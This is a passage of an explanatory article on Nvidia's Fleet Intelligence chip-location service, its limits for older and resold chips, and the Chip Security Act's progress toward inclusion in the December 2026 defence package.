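Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service probably covers used chips less well. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists support for the H100's generation and later, but not for the A100's. In December 2025, Nvidia was looking for ways to support the A100's generation. The service does not run attestation even on the H100, so its location data depends more on trusting the operator's machine.

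Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or how an audit would verify location. It is also unclear what happens when a neocloud sells its servers, since the buyer may not be a neocloud or even an Nvidia customer. If the buyer removes the software, the chips no longer appear in the service, and Nvidia may know only that they were once in a particular data centre.

Under the Chip Security Act, the new owner abroad would need some approved mechanism, regardless of its relationship with Nvidia. For the second-hand market, this is the bill's main advantage over a voluntary programme. Its main disadvantage is that the department might accept certifications or infrequent audits, which could be weaker than the software Nvidia already requires of neoclouds.

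### The bill in December 2026

Support in Congress grew in November during the scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US prosecutors are investigating over alleged smuggling to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export-control laws. Foster said the scandal had won over some of his colleagues.

On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott approved putting the Chip Security Act and two other China-related bills in the annual defence package. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported that Scott was the last leader who needed to agree, and that negotiators had made only minimal changes to the bills. She described the requirement as "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that the Act still allows a choice of methods.

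There was no final text or vote by 5 December, though Eastland's sources expected the package within days. Both chambers must still pass it and the president must sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act now has a good chance of becoming law.

Foster already plans to propose a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would have to check its licence before connecting. The Chip Security Act would at most help BIS find a diverted server, which could keep running.
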